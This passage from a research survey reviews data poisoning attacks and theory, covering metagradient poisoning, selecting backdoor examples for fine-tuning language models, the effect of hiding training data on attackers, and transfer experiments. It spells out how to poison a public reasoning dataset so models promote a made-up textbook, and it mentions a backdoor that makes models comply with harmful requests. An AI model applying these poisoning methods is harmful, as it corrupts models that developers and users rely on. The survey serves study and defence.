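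They then tried to find the most harmful attack and prove that no other could do more harm. They made 128 attempts of an hour each, and none produced a proof. With their new method, the best possible attack could still have caused a loss between 4.2% and 78.3% higher than the best one found. The attacks they found may be the best ones, but nobody can yet prove it. Costa and colleagues also report that earlier work on ridge regression, a similarly simple model, found provably optimal attacks only for toy examples.

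Researchers have proved more about the easier problem of making the learner produce a bad model that the attacker has already chosen as a target. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) repeatedly add the point on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most, and then retrain. They proved that for convex learners, given enough poison, this gets as close as the attacker likes to any model that training could produce. They also derived a minimum number of poisoned points for reaching a given target. The proof doesn't cover choosing the target, so the attacker still has to find the one that does the most harm within their budget.

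### Approximations for neural networks

Neural networks add a further problem because the attacker cannot replace their training with a simple set of equations. A network learns through thousands of small updates, and changing one poisoned image slightly can alter all the updates that follow. To calculate the exact effect, the attacker has to trace it back through the whole training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that doing this directly would require terabytes of storage even for a toy model that reads handwritten digits.

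Researchers have therefore used several approximations:

- Muñoz-González and colleagues ran training in reverse to recover each earlier state of the model without storing it. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they applied this only to a network with a single layer.
- *MetaPoison* (2020) looks only a few updates ahead.
- *Witches' Brew* (2020) adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would.
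- Koh and colleagues, who worked with simpler models, picked a set of "decoy" parameters with high test error and then looked for poison that would lead the learner to them.

A weak approximation can make a learner look safer than it is. *MetaPoison* recounts that Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack failed on deep networks, so they concluded that these networks might be more resilient to poisoning than other learners. Later attacks suggest that much of this apparent resilience came from the weakness of the earlier attack.

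The clearest evidence is from Engstrom and colleagues, who made the exact calculation practical. Their method saves the model at a few points during training and recomputes the steps in between as needed. They had to modify the learner, because with standard training the calculated effects were often infinite or useless. They then optimised 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, to make the model worse in general, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same rules, although its inventors had reported a larger drop when the poison did not have to be valid images.

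Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model at every step, with new starting weights and a new data order, so the poison could not depend on one set of random choices. The poison did depend somewhat on their modifications to the learner. When they added the same images to a standard model's training data, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. That is still a much larger drop than the earlier attack caused, but nobody has shown that it is the largest that 1,000 images could cause.

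### Choosing which examples to poison

Backdoor attackers face a similar problem even when the trigger is fixed, because they must still choose which examples to put it in. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same within each of three backdoor tasks. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900, and measuring the strength of one choice requires training a model on it.

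Attackers with access to the model's internals can instead estimate how much each example would help and pick the highest-scoring ones. But these estimates don't account for how the examples work together. In one task, the best set of four examples that researchers found by adding one at a time succeeded 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never worked.

Muhamed and colleagues also built a search that doesn't use the model's internals. It trains a small model on the results of past training runs to predict which sets of examples will work, tests the most promising sets, and updates the small model with what it finds. The table compares the methods' average success over the three tasks.

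| How the attacker chooses the poison | Training runs | Uses the model's internals | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | 1,500 | No | 24% |
| At random, keeping the best set | 1,500 | No | 56% |
| Estimates for single examples (five methods) | 10 | Yes | 23% to 40% |
| The best of those methods, with more runs | 1,500 | Yes | 56% |
| Learning from past runs | 1,500 | No | 77% |

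For these tasks, testing many sets of poison helped the attacker more than seeing inside the model. The search also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could fine-tune only through an online service. With 200 training runs and two poisoned examples, the search reached 72%, compared with 16% for an average random pair.

Poison this finely tuned can be fragile. When the researchers doubled the clean data without changing the poison, the attack stopped working under the training method used to search for the poison. Under a more common method, which trains on small batches, it still succeeded up to 71% of the time in some runs. An attacker who relies on such a search must also imitate the victim's training closely and perform hundreds of training runs. A threat model should therefore state how many training runs the attacker can perform, as well as what they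 know.

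## Whether hiding the training data helps: what has been proved

Most attacks that optimise the poison need the clean training data, so a developer might hope to weaken them by keeping that data secret. Two theorems about whether this works seem to contradict each other. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that hiding the data can turn an attack that nearly always works into one that almost never does. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that attackers who see the data are no stronger than attackers who don't, provided the developer can collect more data and change the learner slightly.

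### Committing to the poison before or after the data is drawn

Deng and colleagues define the two kinds of attacker by the order of moves in a game. The data-oblivious version goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the distribution the data will come from, chooses $k$ poison examples.
2. The developer draws $n$ clean examples from that distribution.
3. The developer trains one model on the clean examples and another on the clean and poisoned examples together.
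4. The attacker wins if the poison has changed the result.

In the data-aware version, the first two steps swap places and the attacker sees the clean examples before choosing the poison. Everything else stays the same.

The data-oblivious attacker lacks only the particular examples that the developer drew from the distribution. They can draw as many practice datasets from that distribution as they like and test their poison on each one. Most real outsiders would have to estimate the distribution from a surrogate.

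### How chance correlations help an attacker who can see them

The main theorem is about feature selection, the task of finding which of many measurements affect an outcome. For example, a researcher might have measured the activity of thousands of genes in a few hundred patients and want to know which genes make a disease worse. A drug company that sells a medicine acting on an irrelevant gene might want that gene to be selected.

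LASSO is a standard method for this task. It predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the features, and picks the weights $\theta$ by

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i \cdot \theta)^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n} \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the outcome. The second term penalises large weights, and it makes LASSO set many of them to exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are the ones it selects.

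A feature $j$ keeps a weight of zero as long as

$$|c_j| < \lambda, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,(y_i - x_i \cdot \hat\theta)$$

Here $c_j$ measures how strongly the feature correlates with what the model fails to explain. For an irrelevant feature, this correlation is due to chance and is usually small, but in a dataset with thousands of irrelevant features, a few will come close to the limit.

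The attack adds rows in which feature $j$ is 1, every other feature is 0, and the outcome is 1 or −1. Each row moves $c_j$ by 1 in the direction the attacker chose. An attacker who pushes in the same direction as the chance correlation therefore needs about $\lambda - |c_j|$ rows, so the feature with the largest chance correlation takes the fewest rows to attack.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 and there are 10,000 irrelevant features, whose chance correlations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. An attacker who sees the data can pick the feature with the most extreme correlation, typically about 80, and add 20 rows to reach $\lambda$. An attacker who can't see the data has to pick a feature and a direction at random. The chance correlation is as likely to work against them as for them, so they need 100 rows on average. With 20 rows each, the first attacker succeeds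 about half the time and the second about 3 times in 100,000.

The second attacker might try to push many features at once. The game prevents this by limiting the size of each poison row, without which a single row could have an unlimited effect. Deng and colleagues proved that no set of $k$ rows chosen in advance succeeds with a probability above

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{(\lambda - 2k)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

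where $s$ is the standard deviation of the chance correlations. In the example this is about 2%, so even the cleverest data-oblivious attacker with 20 rows would nearly always fail.

The theorem itself is more general. For any number of poison rows $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, there is a feature-selection problem in which

- LASSO very probably finds the right features on clean data,
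- no data-oblivious attacker with $k$ rows wins with a probability above $\varepsilon_1$, and
- some data-aware attacker with $k$ rows wins with a probability of at least $\varepsilon_2$.

The two probabilities could be 1% and 99%. To get this gap, the proof uses independent features that all follow the same bell curve, and adds irrelevant ones until one of them is almost certain to be vulnerable. Because the features are interchangeable, knowing the distribution does not reveal which one it will be. The theorem shows that secrecy can matter a lot, but real features are rarely so alike, so it does not show how much secrecy matters for a typical dataset.

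### Attackers who see part of the data

To test cases between the two extremes, Deng and colleagues showed attackers a random share of the rows, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. Each attacker picked the most vulnerable feature in the rows they could see, and the researchers counted how many poison rows it took to get that feature selected. In the first test, on artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, attackers who saw no rows needed far more poison rows than those who saw all of them.

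Two medical datasets gave similar results. One covered 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, and the other covered 171 heart patients and 5,748 genes. Even attackers who saw half of the rows could not identify the most vulnerable gene. In some experiments, knowing 20% of the data was hardly better than knowing none, probably because a gene can stand out by chance in a fifth of the patients without standing out in the rest. With images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is a feature and the data is much less noisy, attackers benefited from knowing a smaller share of the data.

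These experiments may exaggerate the value of secrecy on real data. In the artificial test, the attacker who saw no rows picked a feature at random, which is the best such an attacker can do when the features are interchangeable. With real genes, an attacker who knew the distribution could simulate many datasets and find which genes are most often vulnerable. The definition of a data-oblivious attacker therefore allows a stronger attack than a random pick.

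Deng and colleagues also found a gap in classification, where the learner looks for a straight line that separates two classes of points. An attacker who can add a share $\varepsilon$ of poison can cause an error of order $\varepsilon$ if they see the data, but an average error of order $\varepsilon^2$ at most if they don't. With 1% poison, these errors are roughly 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants. But the two attackers also differ in whether they know the true line. The one who sees the labelled data can work it out, while the other has to choose the poison before anyone picks the line. Someone who knew the true line but had not seen the data could also cause an error of order $\varepsilon$, by putting mislabelled points just beside it. So the result shows that hiding the true line helps, but it is little evidence about the effect of hiding the sample.

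### Whether this is security through obscurity

Deng and colleagues argue that relying on secret data does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because their attacker knows every detail of the algorithm and the distribution of the data. Only the random draw of the examples is secret, and cryptography relies on secret random numbers in the same way.

This is a fair description of the theorem, but it fits real datasets less well, because they are hard to replace after a leak and often come from public sources.

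The argument works better when several organisations train a model together using cryptographic protocols that hide each one's data from the others, so a dishonest participant sees only their own. Deng and colleagues suggest that this makes security another reason for organisations to protect privacy. They distinguish it from differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and offers some protection against poisoning even if the attacker has seen all the data.

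### Subsampling as a substitute for secrecy

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) asked whether adaptive attackers, who see the data, are harder for a learner to withstand than oblivious attackers, who don't. Their oblivious attacker corrupts the distribution, and the learner then draws its whole sample from the corrupted version, as in Huber contamination. The attacker in the game above, who submits a fixed list of poison examples, is slightly more flexible, but Blanc and Valiant showed that their results cover this attacker too.

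Some learners have to change to achieve this. For example, suppose a learner counts the heads in a long series of fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. An attacker who commits in advance can hardly affect the answer, because the number of heads varies by chance by much more than 100. An attacker who sees the tosses can always force a "yes" by adding at most 99 heads, however many tosses the learner collects.

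Blanc and colleagues proposed adding a subsampling step. The developer collects a dataset of $m$ examples, lets the attacker see and corrupt it, and then runs the original learner on $n$ examples picked from it at random. The attacker can tailor the poison to the full dataset but cannot know which examples the learner will use.

In the LASSO example, suppose the developer collects 100 times as many rows and trains on a random 1% of them. Chance correlations grow with the square root of the number of rows, so the most extreme one in the full dataset is about 800 instead of 80. A random 1% of the rows contains, on average, 1% of that correlation, or 8. The feature that looked most vulnerable is therefore barely better for the attacker than a random one. The attacker needs about 92 poison rows in the subsample instead of 20, which means planting about 9,200 in the full dataset. Blanc and colleagues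 conclude that the learner in the LASSO result would have withstood the data-aware attacker if it had subsampled first.

They proved that this works for every learner if the attacker can only add examples, and Blanc and Valiant extended the proof to attackers who remove or alter them. The proof cannot simply show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is the same as some oblivious attack, because that is false even for coin tosses. Suppose the attacker may change half of the tosses. After seeing them, the attacker makes them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes, so any two tosses in the subsample match. An oblivious attacker with one fixed plan cannot imitate this, because independent tosses from a single distribution always match only if they always land on the same side. The adaptive attacker's tosses are all heads half the time and all tails the other half.

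But an oblivious attacker who first chose at random between "all heads" and "all tails" would produce exactly the same data. Blanc and Valiant proved that some random mixture of oblivious attacks can always closely imitate the adaptive attack. A learner that withstands every oblivious attack also withstands any mixture of them, so after subsampling it also withstands the adaptive attacker.

A learner that needs only averages over the data, to a fixed precision, can skip the subsampling. Seeing the sample helps an attacker exploit its chance deviations from the distribution, but with enough data these deviations become too small to affect such a learner. According to Blanc and colleagues, every algorithm shown by then to be robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

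### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Deng and colleagues hold both the learner and the amount of data fixed. They show that for LASSO trained on all $n$ rows, there are problems where whether the attacker sees those rows makes a large difference. Blanc and Valiant change both the learner and the amount of data. They compare the original learner, trained on $n$ examples and facing an oblivious attacker, with a modified learner that has a larger dataset and faces an adaptive attacker.

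| | Deng and colleagues | Blanc and Valiant |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | LASSO, the same against both attackers | Any learner, with subsampling added against the adaptive attacker |
| Amount of data | The same against both attackers | More against the adaptive attacker |
| Attacker's budget | A number of rows | Usually a share of the data, so it grows with the dataset |
| Result | For some problems, seeing the data helps a lot | For every problem with a finite set of possible examples, enough extra data cancels the advantage |

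The amount of extra data is "polynomial", which to a theorist means manageable. For an attacker who can only add examples, Blanc and colleagues proved that it is enough to collect

$$m = O\left(\frac{n^4 \log |\mathcal{X}|}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different examples that could exist and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner's chance of success may differ between the two situations. Take a learner that needs 1,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, and let $\varepsilon$ be 10%. Ignoring the constant factor, the developer would have to collect about 70 million billion examples and train on 1,000 of them. Blanc and Valiant's bound for other kinds of corruption also grows with the fourth power of $n$.

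These are guarantees for the worst possible learner, and much less data may be enough in practice, as in the LASSO example. But some tasks do need a lot more. One is estimating how many different values a distribution can produce, given that all of them are equally likely. If there are a million values, a learner can make a good estimate from a few thousand examples by counting how often values repeat. A sample that small contains few repeats, so an attacker who sees it can remove them by deleting a handful of examples. Blanc and Valiant proved that the learner needs on the order of a million examples against this attacker, whereas thousands are enough against one who deletes examples without seeing the sample.

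For some problems, no amount of data makes up for the loss of secrecy. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a task that can be learned when an oblivious attacker adds examples but not when an adaptive one does. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem because the task has infinitely many possible examples, which makes the required $m$ infinite. They describe the task as somewhat contrived, and data on a computer always has a finite number of bits.

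The equivalence also holds only between attackers who can make the same kind of change. A nasty-noise attacker, for instance, can choose which honest examples to replace, while a malicious-noise attacker cannot. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any fixed factor there is a learning problem where fast learners can tolerate a rate of malicious noise that many times higher than the rate of nasty noise they can tolerate. Results about attackers who can only add data therefore don't cover a developer who keeps the data secret but lets someone overwrite chosen records.

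### Attackers who do not know the distribution

Some attackers know even less than the data-oblivious one. In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners*, Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016) studied a "blind" attacker who has not seen the data, does not know the learning algorithm, and knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one. For example, the attacker might know that incomes follow a bell curve without knowing its centre. They left to future work the "informed" attacker, which Deng and colleagues call data-oblivious.

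A blind attacker can still do harm by sending plausible data. In the mimic attack, the poison comes from another member of the same family, so the learner can't tell which of the two sources is the honest one except by their shares. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.75, the attack reduces the effective number of examples from $n$ to

$$\frac{(2\alpha - 1)^2}{1 - \alpha}\, n$$

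With 1,000 examples, 600 of them honest, the learner can do no better in the worst case than with about 100 honest ones alone, up to constant factors. When half or more of the data is poison, the two sources can become impossible to tell apart, and collecting more data doesn't help.

These attacks need a very large share of poisoned data. At 10% poison, the formula gives no reduction. The result also concerns the worst combination of true distribution and poison, which a blind attacker can't be sure of hitting because they don't know which distribution to avoid. Beatson and colleagues show that hiding even the distribution does not make a learner safe from someone who supplies close to half of its data, but their bounds reveal little about the threat from an outsider who controls 1%.

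### What this means for a developer

Secrecy is most valuable when a dataset has few examples and many features, and the attacker can choose which feature to exploit. Genetic studies are often like this. A hospital with 200 patients cannot collect a hundred times as many and then subsample, so it has good reason to hide its records from anyone who might contribute false ones. It should hide nearly all of them, because partial knowledge helped attackers considerably when the data was less noisy.

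Keeping the clean data secret does little against attacks that don't depend on that data. It would not have stopped the dictionary attack on spam filters or the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

If a developer has more data than they can use, subsampling offers similar protection without requiring the data to stay private. The random choice of training examples must still be secret, but it is as easy to replace as a random seed. The developer can also make this choice after the data is complete, when it is too late for an attacker to respond. For most models, however, leaving out data would reduce accuracy.

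A developer who tests a defence only against data-oblivious attackers should say so, because the LASSO theorem shows that the same learner can fail almost every time once the data leaks. Hiding the data would also stop protecting the learner if the developer later published the dataset and kept accepting contributions, since the next attacker could study the old examples before choosing the poison.

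## Testing how attacks fare when the attacker knows less

The theorems about hidden training data deal with only one thing an attacker might not know. Researchers use experiments to find out how much the rest matters. They start with an attacker who knows everything, then take away one piece of knowledge, keeping the attack method and the number of poisoned items the same, and measure how much less often the attack succeeds. The attacker replaces whatever is missing with a surrogate, so the experiment measures transfer, meaning how often poison prepared on a surrogate succeeds against the real target.

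Ideally, the experiment measures three success rates: one for an attacker with full knowledge, one for the limited-knowledge attacker's poison on the surrogate, and one for the same poison on the victim. A real attacker sees only the second rate before committing to the attack, and it can be much higher than the third.

### Attacks that need little knowledge to begin with

The dictionary attack, an early attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, can work when the attacker knows nothing about the victim except their language. Huang and colleagues describe tests on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, that compared an ideal attack with three based on real word lists. One list was a spell-checker's dictionary, and the other two were sets of 90,000 and 25,000 words from Usenet, an old discussion network. The attacks did serious damage even when attack messages were a small percentage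 of the training set.

The focused attack, which tries to block one expected message, needs more knowledge because the attacker has to guess the message's words. In the tests, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly. Averaged over 200 target messages, the attack was still highly effective with a small share of attack messages in a training set of 5,000. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so a correct guess makes that word look more like spam, while a missed word keeps its old score. An attacker who knows fewer words therefore loses only some of the effect.

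The attack on the network traffic detector shows more clearly how a little knowledge helps. The detector finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic and treats variation along those patterns as normal. An attacker who plans to flood a target therefore wants traffic on the route to that target to vary as much as possible during training. If $x$ is the existing traffic and $c$ is the traffic the attacker adds, then

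$$\text{Var}(x + c) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(c) + 2\,\text{Cov}(x, c)$$

Huang and colleagues' "uninformed" attacker can't see any traffic and adds extra traffic at random, so the last term is about zero. A "locally informed" attacker sees the traffic at their own entry point and can add more when it is already heavy, which makes the last term positive. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the existing traffic and 5 for the extra traffic. Random additions raise the variance from 100 to 125, while additions that rise and fall exactly with the existing traffic raise it to 225.

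The locally informed attacker got 28% of floods past the detector, up from 3.67% without poisoning. With the same amount of extra traffic, the uninformed attacker did worse, and a "globally informed" attacker, who knew the present and future traffic on every link, did better. The globally informed attacker is hypothetical, but the locally informed one is realistic, because anyone who controls an entry point can measure the traffic passing through it.

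### StingRay and the value of secret features

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues tested each dimension of their FAIL model separately, using their own attack, StingRay. One test targeted Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that checks for 545,333 features, such as permissions an app requests or web addresses in its code. The attacker wants Drebin to classify a malicious app as harmless. StingRay picks harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each. The attacker then releases these altered apps, hoping they end up in the training set. As Drebin learns that these features occur in harmless apps, it becomes less likely to flag the malicious one.

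The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the attack works only if the altered apps still pass as harmless. To check this, the researchers built altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the antivirus service that supplied Drebin's labels. Of 11,847 made from apps that VirusTotal considered harmless, 89% still passed as harmless.

They then simulated 1,717 attacks for each level of knowledge, with at most 425 poisoned apps per attack, or 0.5% of the training set. The last column of the table counts only attacks that the attacker launched after seeing them work on the surrogate.

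| What the attacker has | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| A different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The right algorithm with the wrong settings | 38% | 35% |
| 10% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| None of the training data, but 43,865 similar apps | 36% | 29% |
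| None of the training data, but 8,514 similar apps | 53% | 21% |
| Full knowledge, but can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker weakened the attack by far the most. It also misled the attacker, who would have expected to succeed more than three quarters of the time. Drebin adds up a weight for each feature it finds, so a surrogate that lacks most of the malicious app's suspicious features gives the app a nearly harmless score even before any poisoning. A few poisoned apps then seem to be enough, but the real detector still counts the hidden features.

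Missing training data mattered less, and not knowing the algorithm or its settings mattered least. An attacker with none of Drebin's data could still succeed more than half as often as one with full knowledge by collecting enough similar apps.

The results were different for a neural network that classifies small photographs. The attacker wanted it to give one chosen photograph the wrong label, and could use up to 64 poisoned images. With full knowledge, StingRay succeeded 70% of the time. Hiding the outer 39% or 66% of each image's pixels gave success rates of 63% and 71%, respectively. Attackers who used a smaller network as their surrogate succeeded 65% to 67% of the time, and those with only 70% of the training images succeeded 68% of the time. Success fell furthest, to 62%, for an attacker who had 80% of the victim's images plus others from the same source. Suciu and colleagues suspect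 that this attacker sometimes built poison on images that the victim had never trained on, so nothing in the victim's data reinforced the poison.

Doing without an image's border is much easier than doing without most of an app's features, because the object is usually in the middle of the image. The photograph tests also favored every attacker, because the researchers fed the poison into the network in small batches during an update and chose the mix of poisoned and clean images per batch that worked best for the attack. An outsider rarely has that much influence over the order of training.

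In the photograph experiments, even the attacker with full knowledge expected to succeed 78% of the time but succeeded only 70% of the time. Suciu and colleagues traced the gap to the training software, which processed images in a slightly different order on each run. This randomness therefore lowered the attacker's success rate more than not knowing the victim's exact architecture lowered the other attackers' rates.

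Real attackers usually face several limits at once. On Drebin, an attacker with 10% of the data succeeded 27% of the time, one who could change only 40% of the features succeeded 32% of the time, and one with both limits succeeded 16% of the time. If each limit cut successes by the same proportion whether or not the other applied, the combined rate would be about 17%, close to the measured rate. Experiments that impose only one limit at a time therefore overestimate how often a realistic attacker succeeds.

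The attacker's ability to change features can also matter more than knowledge. StingRay succeeded only 6% of the time against the system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, even when the attacker had full knowledge, because the attacker could change only the features that came from tweets. It succeeded 5% of the time against a system that predicts data breaches when the attacker could influence few of the features, and 63% of the time when the attacker could influence more.

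### Poison prepared on a different kind of model

StingRay targets a single input, whereas *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who want to make a model worse in general. These attackers know the features but not the training data or the type of model. They collect similar data, train a surrogate on it, and adjust their poison to damage the surrogate as much as possible.

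In one experiment, each victim learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 500 clean images and 125 poisoned ones added by the attacker, so poison made up 20% of the final training set. The researchers prepared poison on eight surrogates and tested it on thirteen victims. For most types of model, they used a simple version with a strong penalty on complexity and a complex version with a weak penalty. The table shows the error rates of some of the victims, averaged over ten runs. In a curved support vector machine, the boundary between the classes can bend.

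| Victim | No poison | Full knowledge | Poison from simple logistic regression | Poison from simple linear support vector machine | Poison from complex curved support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex linear support vector machine | 4% | 34% | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| Simple linear support vector machine | 4% | 9% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| Complex curved support vector machine | 3% | 37% | 4% | 5% | 42% |
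| Convolutional neural network | 4% | Not tested | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Random forest | 5% | Not tested | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The choice of surrogate mattered far more than whether the attacker could see the training data. Poison made using simple logistic regression severely damaged linear models but did not harm the nonlinear support vector machine. When the surrogate had the same algorithm and settings as the victim but different training data, the victim's error rate was within five percentage points of the full-knowledge result for all eight models, and usually within two.

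In several cases, the attacker did more damage without full knowledge than with it. In the most striking example, the full-knowledge attack on a simple linear support vector machine produced an error rate of 9%, while poison prepared on another model raised it to 26%. A developer who tested only the full-knowledge attack would have thought the model robust. That attack can get stuck at a local maximum of damage, and a surrogate model on which the damage varies more smoothly can lead the attacker to a higher one. An experiment may therefore find no loss from missing knowledge only because its full-knowledge attack was weak.

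Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, had almost the same error rate on the digits with poison as without it, whichever surrogate the attacker used. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, 20% poison raised their error rate from about 22% to as much as 31%. These figures cover only poison optimised against a surrogate, because nobody had a way to optimise it directly against random forests, and Demontis and colleagues considered doing so against neural networks an open problem. For neural networks, the better attack that Engstrom's team published in 2025 did far more damage with a much smaller share of poison.

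### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a surrogate should work. Suppose the attacker can move a poisoned example a small distance $\varepsilon$ from its starting point. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss on clean test data, meaning the direction in which moving the example raises that loss fastest, with a length equal to how fast it rises. An attacker who knows the victim moves the example straight along $g$ and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$ instead, and raises the victim's loss by about

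$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}$$

Dividing the second gain by the first gives the gradient alignment:

$$R = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, $R$ is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using the surrogate. At 60 degrees the attacker gets half of the full-knowledge gain, and at 90 degrees none of it.

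The damage also depends on the length of $g$, which depends only on the victim. Models with a strong penalty on complexity tend to have shorter gradients, and in the full-knowledge tests the attacks generally did less damage to them than to complex versions of the same model.

The formula describes one small step, but a real attack takes many. In the experiments, attacks using a surrogate repeatedly did better than attacks with full knowledge, which the formula rules out because $R$ can never exceed 1. Across pairs of surrogate and victim, the correlation between alignment and the share of the full-knowledge error rate that the attacker achieved was 0.31 for poisoning digit classifiers, compared with 0.91 for attacking them after training. Alignment is therefore a weak guide to how well poison will transfer. An attacker also can't calculate it without access to the victim, so Demontis and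 colleagues advise attackers to find out how strongly the victim penalises complexity and to train a surrogate with a similar penalty.

### When the victim trains differently

Threat models often leave out whether the attacker knows the ordinary details of how the victim trains. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much these details matter, using published attacks that make an image classifier mislabel a chosen picture without the attacker changing any labels. The original tests of some of these attacks used victims that trained with the Adam algorithm and did not randomly crop or flip the training images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to the more common stochastic gradient descent, or added cropping and flipping, success rates fell sharply. They also fell when the victim had a different architecture from the attacker's surrogate.

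None of these changes was meant as a defence. These attacks rely on precise pixel patterns that place the poison close to the target in the network's internal features, and a network that trains differently learns different features. Developers can't count on this protection, however, because many use standard training recipes that an attacker could copy.

Attacks on language models often don't need such precision, because the attacker can write text that demonstrates the behaviour they want. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) attacked public datasets of worked reasoning, which developers use to teach models to think through a problem before answering. Their attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, weights or training settings, or whether the developer will train it further.

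The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a public dataset of 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers, and picks 10 questions about organic chemistry.
2. The attacker has a language model produce reasoning that recommends a made-up chemistry textbook.
3. A language model blends that reasoning into the reasoning for the 10 questions. The questions and their correct answers stay the same.
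4. The attacker publishes the dataset and waits for developers to download it.

After training on this dataset, a 14-billion-parameter model recommended the textbook in 79% of its answers to requests for chemistry study materials, and never in answers on other topics. It also did better on standard tests of mathematics and science than before training, which would encourage developers to keep using the dataset. Chemistry questions could also be used to advertise an unrelated privacy service, which then appeared in 69% of answers about online privacy. False claims were harder to plant. A wrong definition of a chemical concept appeared in 43% of relevant answers, and an exaggerated claim about privacy software in 22%.

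Chaudhari and colleagues then varied what the attacker did not know. The attack worked better on larger models across the range they tested, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. More passes through the data also made it more effective, up to about three or four. Further training on an equal amount of clean data only reduced the textbook attack's success rate from 81% to 80%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, two rounds of training on preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems reduced the success rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell by about 13 percentage points.

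This attacker knows more than the list of unknowns suggests, because they publish the whole dataset and so know everything the victim learns from at that stage. All the victims were also from one model family, Qwen2.5. Souly and colleagues provide better evidence that such attacks work across families. Their backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, worked in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Neither team compared these attacks with versions that made full use of knowledge about the victim, so their results show that the attacks can work without that knowledge, but not how much better they would work with it. Muhamed and colleagues' search for the best examples to poison suggests that the gain could be large, though its results depended on imitating the victim's training closely.

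### When the attacker does not know the defence

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the developer uses. Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. Most earlier attacks on them tried only to make the predictions as wrong as possible, often by adding extreme values that a filter could spot.

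The new attack balances damage against the risk of detection. The attacker chooses the poison $D_p$ to maximise

$$\alpha\, L(D_{\text{val}}, w) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

where $L$ is the poisoned model's error on clean validation data $D_{\text{val}}$, $w$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the risk of detection. The researchers scale both terms so that neither swamps the other. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about staying hidden.

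To calculate the risk, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and measures its typical error, $\sigma$. They then shift its predictions up and down by $\sigma$, measure how far the poison lies from each shifted version, and multiply the two distances. The risk is zero if the whole batch of poison lies on one of the shifted versions. For example, if the clean model's predictions of loan rates are typically off by two percentage points, the least suspicious poison consists of loans whose rates are all two points above its predictions, or all two points below. Each loan looks ordinary, but together they pull the model in one direction.

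Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this attack on four real datasets against several published defences. These included TRIM, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps only the points that fit it best, and SEVER, which removes points with an unusually large influence on the model. Against the stealthiest version of the attack, most defences left the model with larger errors than having no defence. The defences did better against extreme poison, but some helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The results for neural networks were similar.

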